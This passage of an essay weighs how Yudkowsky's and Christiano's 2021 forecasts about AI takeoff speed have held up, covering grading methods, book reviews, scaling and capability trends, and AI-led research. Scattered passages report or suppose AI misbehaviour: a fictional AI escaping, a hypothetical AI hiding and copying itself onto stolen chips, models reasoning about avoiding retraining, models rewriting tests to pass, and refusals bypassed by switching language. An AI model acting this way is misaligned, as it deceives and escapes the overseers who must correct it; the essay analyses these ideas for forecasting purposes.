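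To check for hindsight bias, the team had readers infer probabilities for three of the documents before the events happened. Their calibration was about as good as for the other 11 documents, which is encouraging, though three documents is a small sample.

The method also allows the kind of comparison that was missing for Kurzweil. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used inferred probabilities to compare intelligence reports with a prediction market on the same questions, and the market was more accurate.

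### Stories about AI

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, is a year-by-year story of AI progress. He made it as realistic as he could but didn't claim that every detail would come true. A story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right. So graders have to count how many details came true, and they have no probabilities for those details.

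In 2025 Jonny Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, graded the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged more than half of them completely correct. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later conceded that the story got many things wrong. They also credited it with anticipating, more than a year before ChatGPT, models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The list is impressive, but they drew it up afterwards, and Kokotajlo was grading his own work.

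Some details don't fit a scale of right and wrong. In the story, AI matches expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta announced a system that played at about that level in 2022. Kokotajlo was right that it would happen, but his date was three years too late, so a strict grader could mark him wrong for underestimating AI.

*AI 2027*, a more detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025, contains many numbers, so it can be scored in a better way. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, progress that takes a year in the scenario takes about eighteen and a half months in reality. The 65% is not the share of predictions that were right.

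Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded themselves, and they chose how to combine the measures. Still, they reported a result that went against their scenario, and they had published the numbers in advance for anyone to check. That makes their scoring considerably better than the scoring behind Kurzweil's 86%. Their score is not yet much evidence about takeoff, because the scenario's large acceleration comes after 2025, when AI begins to do most of the research.

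### Language models as graders

Arb's project took about eight weeks of work, so checking many authors this way would take a lot of time. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried using OpenAI's models to extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found 15, which covered ten of Arb's. It gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb's graders had, though this is a tiny sample. Lehner's graders agreed with one another about as often.

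Extraction was less stable. When Spicer ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same article, it found between six and 17 predictions, while the newer o1 found between 12 and 17. He also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, and expected more examples to raise the match to about 90%. That would show that a model can learn Arb's habits, but some of the disagreement is about those habits.

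Spicer wasn't sure the method would work where predictions are only implied, as they often are in the 2021 dialogues. More recent systems use language-model agents that search the web and write new forecasting questions, and other checks reject any that nobody could resolve. These systems help more with future disputes than old ones, because they can include a date and a threshold in a new question but can't add them to what somebody said in 2021.

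A current model has also been trained on text about the outcomes, so its judgments may show a form of hindsight bias. Researchers could reduce this by using a model trained only on text from before the events, as long as it was good enough to interpret the argument.

### What the 2021 transcripts would allow

Much of the 2021 argument was about how intelligence works, and no calendar date will settle that. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend classifying predictions before judging them, and a grader of the transcripts would need to do the same. For the claims about observable events, the earlier projects suggest a fair procedure:

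1. **Choose the documents and the rule for extracting claims before grading anything.** The transcripts are well suited to this, because MIRI published long, dated logs that include the dull claims as well as the memorable ones.
2. **Decide in advance how to treat near misses, linked claims and conditions.** Lehner's team left out conditional forecasts. Doing so here would remove a lot, including several of Christiano's forecasts about self-driving cars.
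3. **Separate the people who infer probabilities from the people who check outcomes.** This is possible, but anyone who can follow the technical shorthand probably knows what has happened in AI since.
4. **Use several graders with no stake in the result, and publish how often they agree.** They could do this easily for Tesla or Codex. For "things feel crazy", most would have to answer that they didn't know.
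5. **Compare each claim with what informed people expected at the time.** Metaculus has forecasts from 2021 on some of the same subjects, though few match the wording in the logs.
6. **Infer a probability for both men on every claim.** This is the hardest step, since one of them often said nothing about the other's forecast.
7. **Publish every grade and pay for corrections.** Nothing in the transcripts prevents this.

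Even a perfect scoring procedure would have few claims to work with. Suppose graders could settle a dozen independent forecasts that readers had interpreted as 75% likely. If the forecaster was perfectly calibrated, the share that came true would typically differ from 75% by 12 or 13 percentage points through luck alone. A sample that small might reveal gross overconfidence but not a modest difference in skill.

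The same people should read both sides, because reading one man more generously than the other would be as much of a problem here as with the 2008 debate. Suppose a jump in some ability occurs, and a reader thinks Yudkowsky's remarks implied a 30% chance of it and Christiano's 20%. Yudkowsky earns 0.58 bits. One of Lehner's readers tended to infer numbers nine points higher than another did. If a reader who was more generous by that amount had handled only Christiano's remarks, the figures would be 30% and 29%, and Yudkowsky would earn only 0.05 bits. If that reader had handled both men's remarks, the figures would be 39% and 29%, and Yudkowsky would still earn 0.43 bits.

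## Why do some reviewers say the gradualists gained credibility?

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this book for general readers, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Several reviewers also judged how Yudkowsky's older expectations about AI had turned out, and some concluded that gradualists had understood the technology better. Unlike the people who scored Asimov and Kurzweil, these reviewers didn't use extraction rules or independent graders. They picked the facts they thought most important, and some of those facts are much better evidence than others.

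### The verdicts

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), accused Yudkowsky and Soares of being "persistently unable to update their priors". Collier edits the magazine *Asterisk* and counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI. She pointed out that AI has improved quickly but along fairly predictable lines. Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and in her view it has already spent plenty of time there.

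She also complained that nothing seemed to change Yudkowsky's conclusions. In 2008 he pictured AI as programs that people would write by hand, and for years he doubted that neural networks would get far, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The leading systems are now neural networks, and he still expects the same catastrophe. Christiano deserves some credit for expecting neural networks to keep improving. But Yudkowsky's mistake was about which method would work, and he could still be right about how suddenly that method would take off.

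William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, wrote, "Sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely." *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects objections to the book, reprints the passage. MacAskill thought that AI able to automate AI research might still become superintelligent within months or years, but he saw no good argument for anything as abrupt as the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky had once entertained.

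MacAskill's views had been moving toward expecting powerful AI sooner, and he hadn't switched from Yudkowsky's side. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and an explosion in AI's abilities soon afterwards. Asked about his review, he guessed that once AI fully automates AI research, a single year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. He still gave a much larger explosion a 10 to 20% chance, so he doesn't think the evidence is close to settling the matter.

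Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, defended the book and told Collier that she had not described the authors' position as they would themselves. But he agreed with her about the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. He said the idea that AI would cross it very fast was understandable at the time but had turned out to be "quite wrong". In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted Ladish's comment but considered the old argument "more correct than incorrect".

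### Does the book need a sudden takeoff?

Defenders of the book replied that its argument holds however fast AI progresses. Yudkowsky said this in response to an earlier version of Collier's review. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, made the case at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). He pointed out that the AI in the book's fictional scenario can't improve itself much until people have already lost control of the world. The book's authors wrote it that way to show that they weren't relying on self-improvement. thezvi gave MacAskill a similar answer and added that AI's abilities had sometimes jumped.

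In a comment under Harms's essay, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to describe the book's premise as FOOM, but she still thought it required "a pretty radical discontinuity". Sable, the AI in the book's story, thinks for sixteen hours overnight and comes up with a workable plan to escape. Another commenter replied that weaker versions of Sable had probably had the same thoughts without being able to act on them, and thought the three technical advances behind Sable were comparable to those that separated GPT-4 from GPT-5.

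Other reviewers had read the book much as Collier did. Scott Alexander thought the authors really do imagine a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes frightening too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about it but said he didn't understand why they imagine this. The computer scientist Boaz Barak found an unstated assumption that a sharp threshold separates superintelligent AI from everything before it. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, complained that the people he was debating kept switching between saying that a thing would happen and saying that it would happen even if AI improved gradually.

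This switching makes the record harder to score. If the argument for catastrophe holds at any speed, steady progress is no evidence against it. But Yudkowsky also made forecasts about speed, and those still count even though the book doesn't rely on them. Harms himself thinks Yudkowsky's default guess is a takeoff so fast that the first AI to get ahead could seize everything. The reviewers can therefore count steady progress against those forecasts. To count it against the book, they must also argue that a gradual takeoff would let people learn from weaker systems how to control stronger ones.

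MacAskill made this argument by quoting Christiano, who agrees that people must succeed on the first "critical" try but denies that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Harms answered that Yudkowsky considers present work insufficient, not irrelevant. Collier claimed only that gradual progress gives humanity a reasonable chance. That would be enough to rebut the claim that everyone will certainly die, but it falls far short of showing that gradualists have been right about takeoff.

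### Which facts favour the gradualists?

The table lists the main evidence for the gradualists, including some measurements published after the reviews. A fact counts in their favor only if they expected it more strongly than Yudkowsky did.

| Evidence | Did gradualists predict it? | How surprising is it on Yudkowsky's view? |
|---|---|---|
| AI has spent years between village idiot and Einstein | Broadly | **Very**, if current models belong in that range |
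| Models improve predictably as they get larger | Yes, though the pattern was already known | Slightly |
| METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index rise steadily | Not on these measures, which didn't exist in 2021 | Slightly |
| Several laboratories are close to the front | Yes | Slightly |
| Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, without a figure | Slightly |
| World output still grows at about its usual rate | Yes, for this stage | Not at all |

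Normal economic growth doesn't favor either side, since both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected it to continue until AI was close to surpassing people. The other items are harder to judge.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky had drawn the village idiot and Einstein as almost the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees. If AI moves along this scale at a roughly steady speed, it should pass through the whole human range very quickly. ChatGPT could already hold a conversation and answer many exam questions when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Anyone who places that version above the village idiot has to accept that AI took years to get from that point to its current level.

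Yudkowsky never said how probable a long stay in the gap was, so readers have to infer a number. Suppose he gave AI a 5% chance of staying there for three years and Christiano gave it 60%. The likelihood ratio would be 12, or about 3.6 bits in Christiano's favour, far more than Yudkowsky gained on the Olympiad. A more generous reader might infer 20% for Yudkowsky, which would give Christiano only 1.6 bits. Even that would make the gap the best single piece of evidence on the gradualists' list.

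In defence of the old argument, thezvi wrote that AI will probably cross the gap in years rather than decades, and that most people make the opposite mistake of not seeing that AI smarter than Einstein is coming soon. Yudkowsky looks good compared with those people, but this doesn't help him against the gradualists, because Christiano didn't expect decades either. He thought AI would double the pace of research and then double it again within perhaps six months.

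A better defence of Yudkowsky is that AI may have entered the gap much later than Collier thinks. In the September conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky described GPT-3 and MuZero as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee, even though both beat chimpanzees at a wide variety of tasks. By that standard, a language model could pass a law exam and still rank below the village idiot. He said this in 2021, so he didn't invent it to excuse a failed prediction.

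But this defence is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's scale. If current models still rank below the village idiot, they nevertheless write most of Anthropic's new code, which the scale gave no reason to expect. If they rank above him, AI has spent longer between the village idiot and Einstein than the scale implied. Yudkowsky could reply that he meant the scale to measure only deep generality, but he would then have to explain how an outsider can tell when AI has it.

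### Progress with scale

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's error to its size or to the amount of data or computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in one of these lowers the error by roughly the same percentage. In an earlier version of her review, which *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes, Collier wrote that better algorithms and more computing power had "produced years of predictable advances". She acknowledged that this couldn't rule out a future explosion.

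Researchers had published scaling laws by 2020, so neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gets credit for discovering the pattern. They disagreed about how far it would go. In the public comments of 2021, Christiano expected that more layers, known training methods and simple ways of using extra computation when answering would bring continuous improvement in reasoning, theorem proving and automated research. That describes the following years well, although he expected only crude versions within five years and AI reached gold-medal level in mathematics in less than four. Yudkowsky thought that systems like GPT-3 were probably missing something important.

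This supports Christiano on whether scaling would be enough. It is weaker evidence that progress is smooth, because Yudkowsky had made an exception for this kind of system. Despite his argument from human evolution, he granted that gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections, follows a somewhat more gradual path, at least for "giant layer cakes of transformers". He thought systems like MuZero were different. Language models are mostly layer cakes of transformers, so their steady improvement should have surprised him only a little.

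### Newer measurements

Two measurements make "steady progress" more precise than it was in the reviews. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Epoch AI's index |
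|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No published figure | 167 |

The time horizon doubled almost six times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The index rose by about 10 points a year over the same period, and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the newest model is roughly on the recent trend.

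The trend has steepened, however. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. Over two years, a doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 13, while a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by nearly 300. A forecast that extended the long-run trend from the start of 2024 would have been far too low by 2026, although progress looks steady when measured from 2024.

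Whether this favours the gradualists depends on what they count as a break. Christiano expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research, so a trend that bends upward is consistent with his view. But Cotra had suggested betting on how many trends would break upward within two or three years, and Yudkowsky could reasonably have asked that a doubled growth rate count as a break. Nobody could have named these trends in 2021, because METR and Epoch AI hadn't yet devised the measures.

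Both measures have limits. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, so a jump beyond that point could go unmeasured. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, including the GPT-5 value in the table. Epoch AI's index combines so many benchmarks that a sudden gain on one barely moves the total, so it would hide many of the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind.

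The time horizons do count against one specific kind of jump. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* could easily imagine that language models were "99% there" and lacked only a few additions, such as a loop that keeps them running and a long-term memory. With these, a model might suddenly start pursuing goals without rest, even if it were no smarter than before. Instead, AI's ability to work on long tasks has grown quickly but observably over many successive models.

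### Rival laboratories and spending

Collier contrasted the book with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which several competing AIs become more capable over a period of years and people get many chances to catch them misbehaving. The leading laboratories have in fact stayed close together. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 on its index. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, reported 46.3 for a model that anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE (2026) in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Index points don't convert into months, so it's hard to say how far behind Xiaomi is in time.

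Gradualists expected AI companies to stay close to one another, since they thought competitors would quickly copy or match each improvement. Yudkowsky's default guess is that one AI gains a decisive lead, but only once takeoff begins, so near parity before then doesn't contradict him. Harms also quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have told their story with thousands of superhuman AIs. Near parity is still slightly more likely on the gradualist view, because slow-spreading ideas would have fit Yudkowsky's view better, and ideas haven't spread slowly.

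Several competing AIs may not make anyone safer. thezvi agreed with Harms that competition makes the situation more dangerous, because companies in a race have less room for error and less to invest in safety. The gradualists can be right about the number of leading companies even if Collier is wrong to find that number comforting.

The $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026 is enormous by 2021 standards, and Amazon has since raised its plan, according to *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026). When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in 2021, Yudkowsky's example of a dramatic commitment was a boardroom decision to "invest $100M on scaling the AI". OpenAI spent more than that on GPT-4, which it released 18 months later. But Yudkowsky gave the $100 million figure as an illustration rather than a forecast, and he had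 elsewhere assumed that training runs would keep growing.

Christiano gets credit for expecting investment to climb as fast as it has. The spending also supports his assumption in the argument about EfficientZero that the decisive technology would come from a crowded field. No one has yet proven that a crowded field keeps progress smooth all the way to superintelligence.

### How much was a smooth record worth?

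Yudkowsky's strongest statement against gradual takeoff was about what happens after AI starts doing the research. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reprints a passage he wrote in 2008 about improvements that feed back into the process that produces them. He expected such a process either to peter out or "go FOOM". A gradual takeoff would require the returns to research to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought AI was unlikely to pass through this "soft takeoff keyhole". He thought smooth progress was much more likely when the researcher stays roughly the same, as human brains do while they improve technology.

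He used the equation dy/dt = e^*y* to illustrate the idea, without claiming that AI would literally follow it. Here *y* is the AI's ability, and the more able it is, the faster it improves. If *y* starts at zero, the solution is *y* = −ln(1 − *t*), which is continuous until it goes to infinity at *t* = 1. At *t* = 0.5, ability is growing only twice as fast as at the start, but at *t* = 0.9 it is growing ten times as fast. An observer who stopped measuring at *t* = 0.5 would see progress speeding up a little and might well call it steady.

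This is why thezvi told Collier that continuous progress isn't evidence against a future explosion, and advised her to extend the curves. He overstated this, because a rival who expects more jumps should lose a little credit whenever none occurs. But the loss is small while people still lead most of the research. Suppose Christiano gives each year a 95% chance of passing without a major jump and Yudkowsky gives it 90%. Four years without a major jump would then favor Christiano by about 0.3 bits.

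A slow takeoff would favor Christiano much more strongly. He gave it about a two-in-three chance, so if Yudkowsky's "unlikely" meant 10%, Christiano would score about 2.7 bits more than Yudkowsky.

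## Why do others say Yudkowsky gained, or that nothing has been tested?

Some people think events have raised Yudkowsky's credibility, because he took AI seriously long before most people and it has since become enormously important. Others, including several of his colleagues and defenders, think the years since 2021 can't show whether takeoff will be sudden, because both sides expected ordinary progress first. The two views are compatible only if Yudkowsky gained credibility for something other than his views on takeoff speed.

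### What Yudkowsky was early about

In the argument over Jotto999's essay on forecasting records, one commenter thought Yudkowsky deserved "a bajillion Bayes points" for being decades ahead on the danger from AI. The commenter argued that long-term decisions involve implicit forecasts, so somebody who keeps getting good results must be predicting something correctly. Jotto999 offered Elon Musk as a counterexample, since he has achieved extraordinary things but is famously bad at predicting when they will happen. Another reader added that success can lead to more success whether or not the person forecasts well.

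The commenter is right that Yudkowsky's early decision to work on AI risk is some evidence of foresight. But it only sets him apart from the many people who ignored the subject, and Christiano didn't ignore it. The decision also concerns how important AI would be, not how suddenly it would take off.

Scott Alexander thinks highly of Yudkowsky's judgement but remains unconvinced by the idea of a sudden takeoff. In *Book Review* (2025), about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%. He also recalls that when Yudkowsky decided to promote his ideas by writing Harry Potter fan fiction, Alexander and others gently suggested that this was a poor use of his time. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students who work on AI safety because of it. He says Yudkowsky proved the doubters completely wrong.

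Alexander also describes an old dispute that Yudkowsky won. Around 2005, people objected that nobody would be stupid enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet or let it near a factory. Yudkowsky's side answered with elaborate hacks that an AI might use to escape. Companies later connected their models to the internet routinely, and Alexander now thinks the only reasonable response to the objection is "lol". Yudkowsky was right that isolation wouldn't protect anyone, but the hacks were unnecessary, so he too had overestimated how careful people would be. The dispute has no bearing on whether AI improves in jumps.

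If AI mattered sooner than expected, that may even support Christiano's view, since he predicted large effects from weaker systems. In his comments on Christiano's 2018 post, included in the log of their discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-3 wasn't transforming society because it was "not over the social-transformation threshold". A huge AI industry before any takeover looks a little more like Christiano's story. Yudkowsky can claim credit on the Olympiad gold and against people who thought AI would still be a minor technology in 2026, but both points are mainly about timing.

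The success of general methods bears on takeoff speed. If one system improves at law, programming and translation at once, people get less warning than if engineers have to work on each field separately. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that there were "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once", and language models have done something like this. But Christiano also expected general models to keep improving. And Yudkowsky had called GPT-3's generality shallow, so he can't easily treat its successors' breadth as proof of the deeper generality he was predicting.

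ChatGPT is better evidence for Yudkowsky. He had complained that Christiano's post kept assuming that a precursor with 95% of the technology should have at least 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. OpenAI had been selling access to closely related models for months before November 2022, and the public had hardly noticed. The chat version then reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months. This was a jump in use rather than ability, and it didn't show up in world output, but it fits the kind of gap between technology and impact that Yudkowsky described.

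### Business as usual

The argument that nothing has been tested dates back at least to the 2021 dialogues. Yudkowsky said then that his own story looked a lot like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while in Christiano's, smooth growth ended the world smoothly. Both men would therefore predict the near future by extending straight lines. Yudkowsky said this before the fairly smooth years that followed, so he can't have invented it to explain them.

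In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms says it is a mistake to treat an intelligence explosion as the opposite of predictable, continuous progress. *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still ended in an explosion. Harms thought Collier was treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow". A commenter on his essay went further, saying that many people wrongly think observations from the era of language models should change the conclusion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

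Some defenders of the discontinuity view discount recent progress for a different reason. They think language models may not be the technology that matters. One didn't expect AGI to be "just GPT-7 or Bigger AlphaGo". This person thought that building scientific theories required machinery that existing systems lacked, and that engineers couldn't supply it by adding one unrelated skill after another. Another thought that systems that plan using a learned model of their environment could plausibly become able to destroy the world only a couple of years after attracting heavy investment. This writer found even zero years plausible, and ten implausibly long.

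If they are right, the smooth record of language models is little evidence about takeoff. But this version of the argument, unlike the simpler one, implies that larger and better-trained language models will stall before they can do science on their own. If they don't stall, its defenders will have been wrong about the machinery, even if takeoff later turns out to be sudden.

Harms's third reason is about safety more than speed. He compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid that people detect late. They may have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt to deflect it, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. An AI too weak to take over has little reason to plot a takeover, so the first one strong enough might also be the first to plot seriously, though Harms says this is hard to judge.

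In the comments, Collier objected that Yudkowsky and Soares were being inconsistent about Sable, the AI in their book's story. Sable's misbehaviour supposedly resembles that of real models. If the resemblance is close, she asked, why wouldn't studying those models help people contain Sable? One defender replied that companies' safeguards had failed repeatedly. For example, developers had trained models in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier answered that developers had fixed many such problems once they tried, and that others came from commercial incentives rather than technical difficulty.

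Her objection is good. Anyone who cites the failures of current safeguards as evidence about superintelligence has to count the successes too. Harms can avoid the problem by saying that neither is much evidence, but then he loses some of the book's most persuasive examples.

Raymond Arnold, another defender, is more moderate. In *The title is reasonable* (2025), he says that the book's title is probably true, though he is less confident than its authors, and that their confidence is reasonable given what they believe. This defends them against a charge of exaggeration but leaves open whether the last five years should have made them less sure.

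### Where is the threshold?

In a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares tried to explain why a break should come. He argued that an AI's abilities would at some point start to carry over to many new areas at once, but that the training that had kept it well behaved would not. In *Book Review*, Alexander refers readers to this essay but suggests that he doesn't fully understand it himself.

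Alexander also dislikes how the book's story crosses the threshold. Sable becomes much more intelligent through a new technique for running on many chips at once, which he compares to a deus ex machina. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, this is their main disagreement with everybody else and they should have defended it at length. If they don't think it's likely, he can't see why they included it, except to rig the story in their favour.

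Leaving the threshold's location unspecified also affects the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2021 Yudkowsky had given an 80% chance that AI would cross the threshold within its next ten doublings of ability, spread evenly at 8% per doubling, and Christiano had given 20%, or 2% per doubling. Six doublings then pass without a jump. Yudkowsky had given this a 52% chance and Christiano 88%, so Christiano leads Yudkowsky by about 0.76 bits. If the other four doublings also pass without a jump, his lead grows to two bits.

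So quiet years are a weak test at first, but they become a stronger one, because a threshold that hasn't appeared must lie in the range that remains. After six quiet doublings, the chance of a jump in the next one, on Yudkowsky's view, has risen from 8% to about 15%. Quiet in the last four doublings is a stronger test than quiet in the first six.

This calculation only works if the range stays fixed. Someone who says every year that the threshold is somewhere in the next ten doublings loses a little credit each time, but never enough to put the theory in serious trouble. Yudkowsky gave no range in the dialogues, so nobody can do the calculation with his own numbers.

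Yudkowsky did make some predictions about how AI would behave before the threshold. In his comments on Christiano's post, he imagined a small AI that partly understood its situation and avoided doing things its operators would detect as bad. He expected the operators to be pleased with it. He thought they were less likely to get scared and back off, and he expected somebody else to continue if they did. The book points out that by 2024 people had caught models reasoning about how to avoid retraining, and that the industry didn't shut down. This fits what he expected.

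He also wrote that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing wouldn't start anything, because it wouldn't want to get caught, but that an AI certain of hiding everything would strike. This is one reason he expected behaviour to change suddenly even if the ability to deceive improved gradually. But recent models have cheated at programming tasks by rewriting the tests, and people have noticed. Yudkowsky could say that these models don't understand enough to fear being caught. Even so, they have misbehaved without being able to hide it reliably, unlike the AI he described.

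### What did he expect before 2021?

The argument about business as usual would be weaker if Yudkowsky had adopted it only after seeing modern AI. His fullest earlier account is his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In it, he examines what returns a mind gets from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself more intelligent, and looks for evidence in human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. In the log of his discussion with Christiano, he described the method as taking a historical observation and asking what lower limit it puts on the curve relating effort to results.

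On this account, runaway growth in ability is possible only once AI does much of the reinvesting. While people still design the chips and the algorithms, progress can be steady for a long time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that smooth progress was likely when the researcher stays roughly the same, so he allowed for a long period before takeoff well before anybody could use it as an excuse. The "days or seconds" that MacAskill quotes from the 2013 report, in the passage reprinted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, refers to what happens after that period, and nothing has tested it yet.

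The older writing is much harder to reconcile with how capable AI became during the wait. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's early views on neural networks, desktop computers and the village idiot would have been surprised by enormous data centres running neural networks that write most of an AI company's code but still need people to direct the research.

By September 2021 Yudkowsky had revised his view. He called it a "remarkable fact" that gradient descent can absorb shallow patterns much faster than evolution can write them into genes, and said this had given AI another route to some kinds of ability. A system could therefore be useful in many areas while lacking the deeper generality he thought dangerous. He wrote this after GPT-3, so he gets no credit for predicting that model. It does count as an advance statement about everything since then, including ChatGPT, which was released more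 than a year later.

The score therefore depends heavily on the scorer's starting date. By 2021, the two sides mostly agreed that there would be useful systems that don't run away. They agreed only partly in 2008 and 2013, so if the scoring starts from either of those years, Yudkowsky should lose credit for having had to revise his view.

The 2013 report had proposed a better way to settle such questions. Each side would write down its curves and say which ones history had already ruled out. In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's post offered no such curve, only a default assumption of smoothness. The complaint was fair, but Yudkowsky didn't offer a curve for the coming years either.

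### AI that does AI research

Both sides expect the decisive period to begin when AI speeds up AI research, though they haven't always realised that they agree. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Rob Bensinger took MacAskill to believe that such feedback loops wouldn't speed things up much at first. MacAskill answered that he expected "massive acceleration" and considered it the key challenge.

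Vague language had contributed to the misunderstanding. MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger told Buck Shlegeris that the phrase might have been a polite way of giving it one chance in 10,000. Shlegeris thought MacAskill's figure was about 5%, which is 500 times as high. Bensinger and Shlegeris both follow the debate closely and still read a living author this differently, so it is not surprising that readers disagree about remarks from 2008.

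In comments from 2021, Yudkowsky told a story about automated research, which he stressed was only one possibility he couldn't rule out. DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments, where it tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The company then applies the next version of the AI to itself, which produces something better at rebuilding AIs. The staff get excited and give it ten times the computing power. It becomes deeply general, realises that it should hide, and copies itself onto the internet to continue its research on stolen chips. The story shows that Yudkowsky could accept a stage in which AI helps with research and nothing dramatic happens.

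That stage seems to have arrived. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Those two findings are easy to reconcile. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work instantly, and people spend all their time on the rest. If all the work is necessary and people's time is the only limit, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). At 26% the factor is only 1.35, and it would be lower in practice because supervision takes time. The factor is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

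Under the same formula, smooth automation could produce a sudden result. Raising the automated share from 98% to 99% doubles the pace. In the 2021 dialogues, Richard Ngo argued that AI would have few sharp thresholds in its impact because people would fill in whatever it couldn't do. Yudkowsky said something similar was part of his own model, and was one reason he expected little effect on GDP until AI could bypass the human economy altogether. People smooth out AI's impact as long as some gaps remain for them to fill, but they also slow the pace, so the biggest acceleration comes when the last gaps close.

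Other limits could prevent this. If a fifth of research time before automation was spent waiting for computers, and AI can't shorten the wait, research can never go more than five times faster, or three times faster if the share was a third. These limits match MacAskill's guess that fully automated research would produce three to five years of progress in one, though he didn't derive his figure this way.

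Ramez Naam doubts that the acceleration has begun. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Naam's objection is a useful reminder not to treat the share of work done by AI as a measure of progress, since an AI can lead a quarter of a laboratory's projects without the laboratory discovering anything sooner.

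Other researchers expect much more within two years. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026) reports on a paper by more than 20 of them, which says that AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028 under some tentative extrapolations.

| Evidence | On Christiano's view | On Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | Expected at some stage before AI surpasses people | Allowed, and similar to his 2021 story |
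| The pace of progress hasn't doubled | No problem at this share | No problem at this share |
| OpenAI's results on real research tasks look flat | The doubling he expects may be further away | No problem |
| World output grows at its usual rate | **Awkward**, if AI soon leads most research | Expected until the end |

Only the last row separates the views much, and only if automation continues. Christiano expected world output to be doubling over four years by about the time AI could do machine-learning research unaided. If Claude's share reached 90% while the economy still grew by 3% a year, Yudkowsky would look better on the order of events, whatever happened next.

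A rising pace of research would be harder to interpret than either side's supporters might assume. In Christiano's version, AI doubles the pace, then doubles it again in perhaps six months, and again in three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the six-month doubling and all later ones would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total. In the first month of the six-month doubling, people would see very rapid but continuous progress, and Yudkowsky's supporters would probably call it the start of FOOM.

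## How should an observer update on predictions that were never precise?

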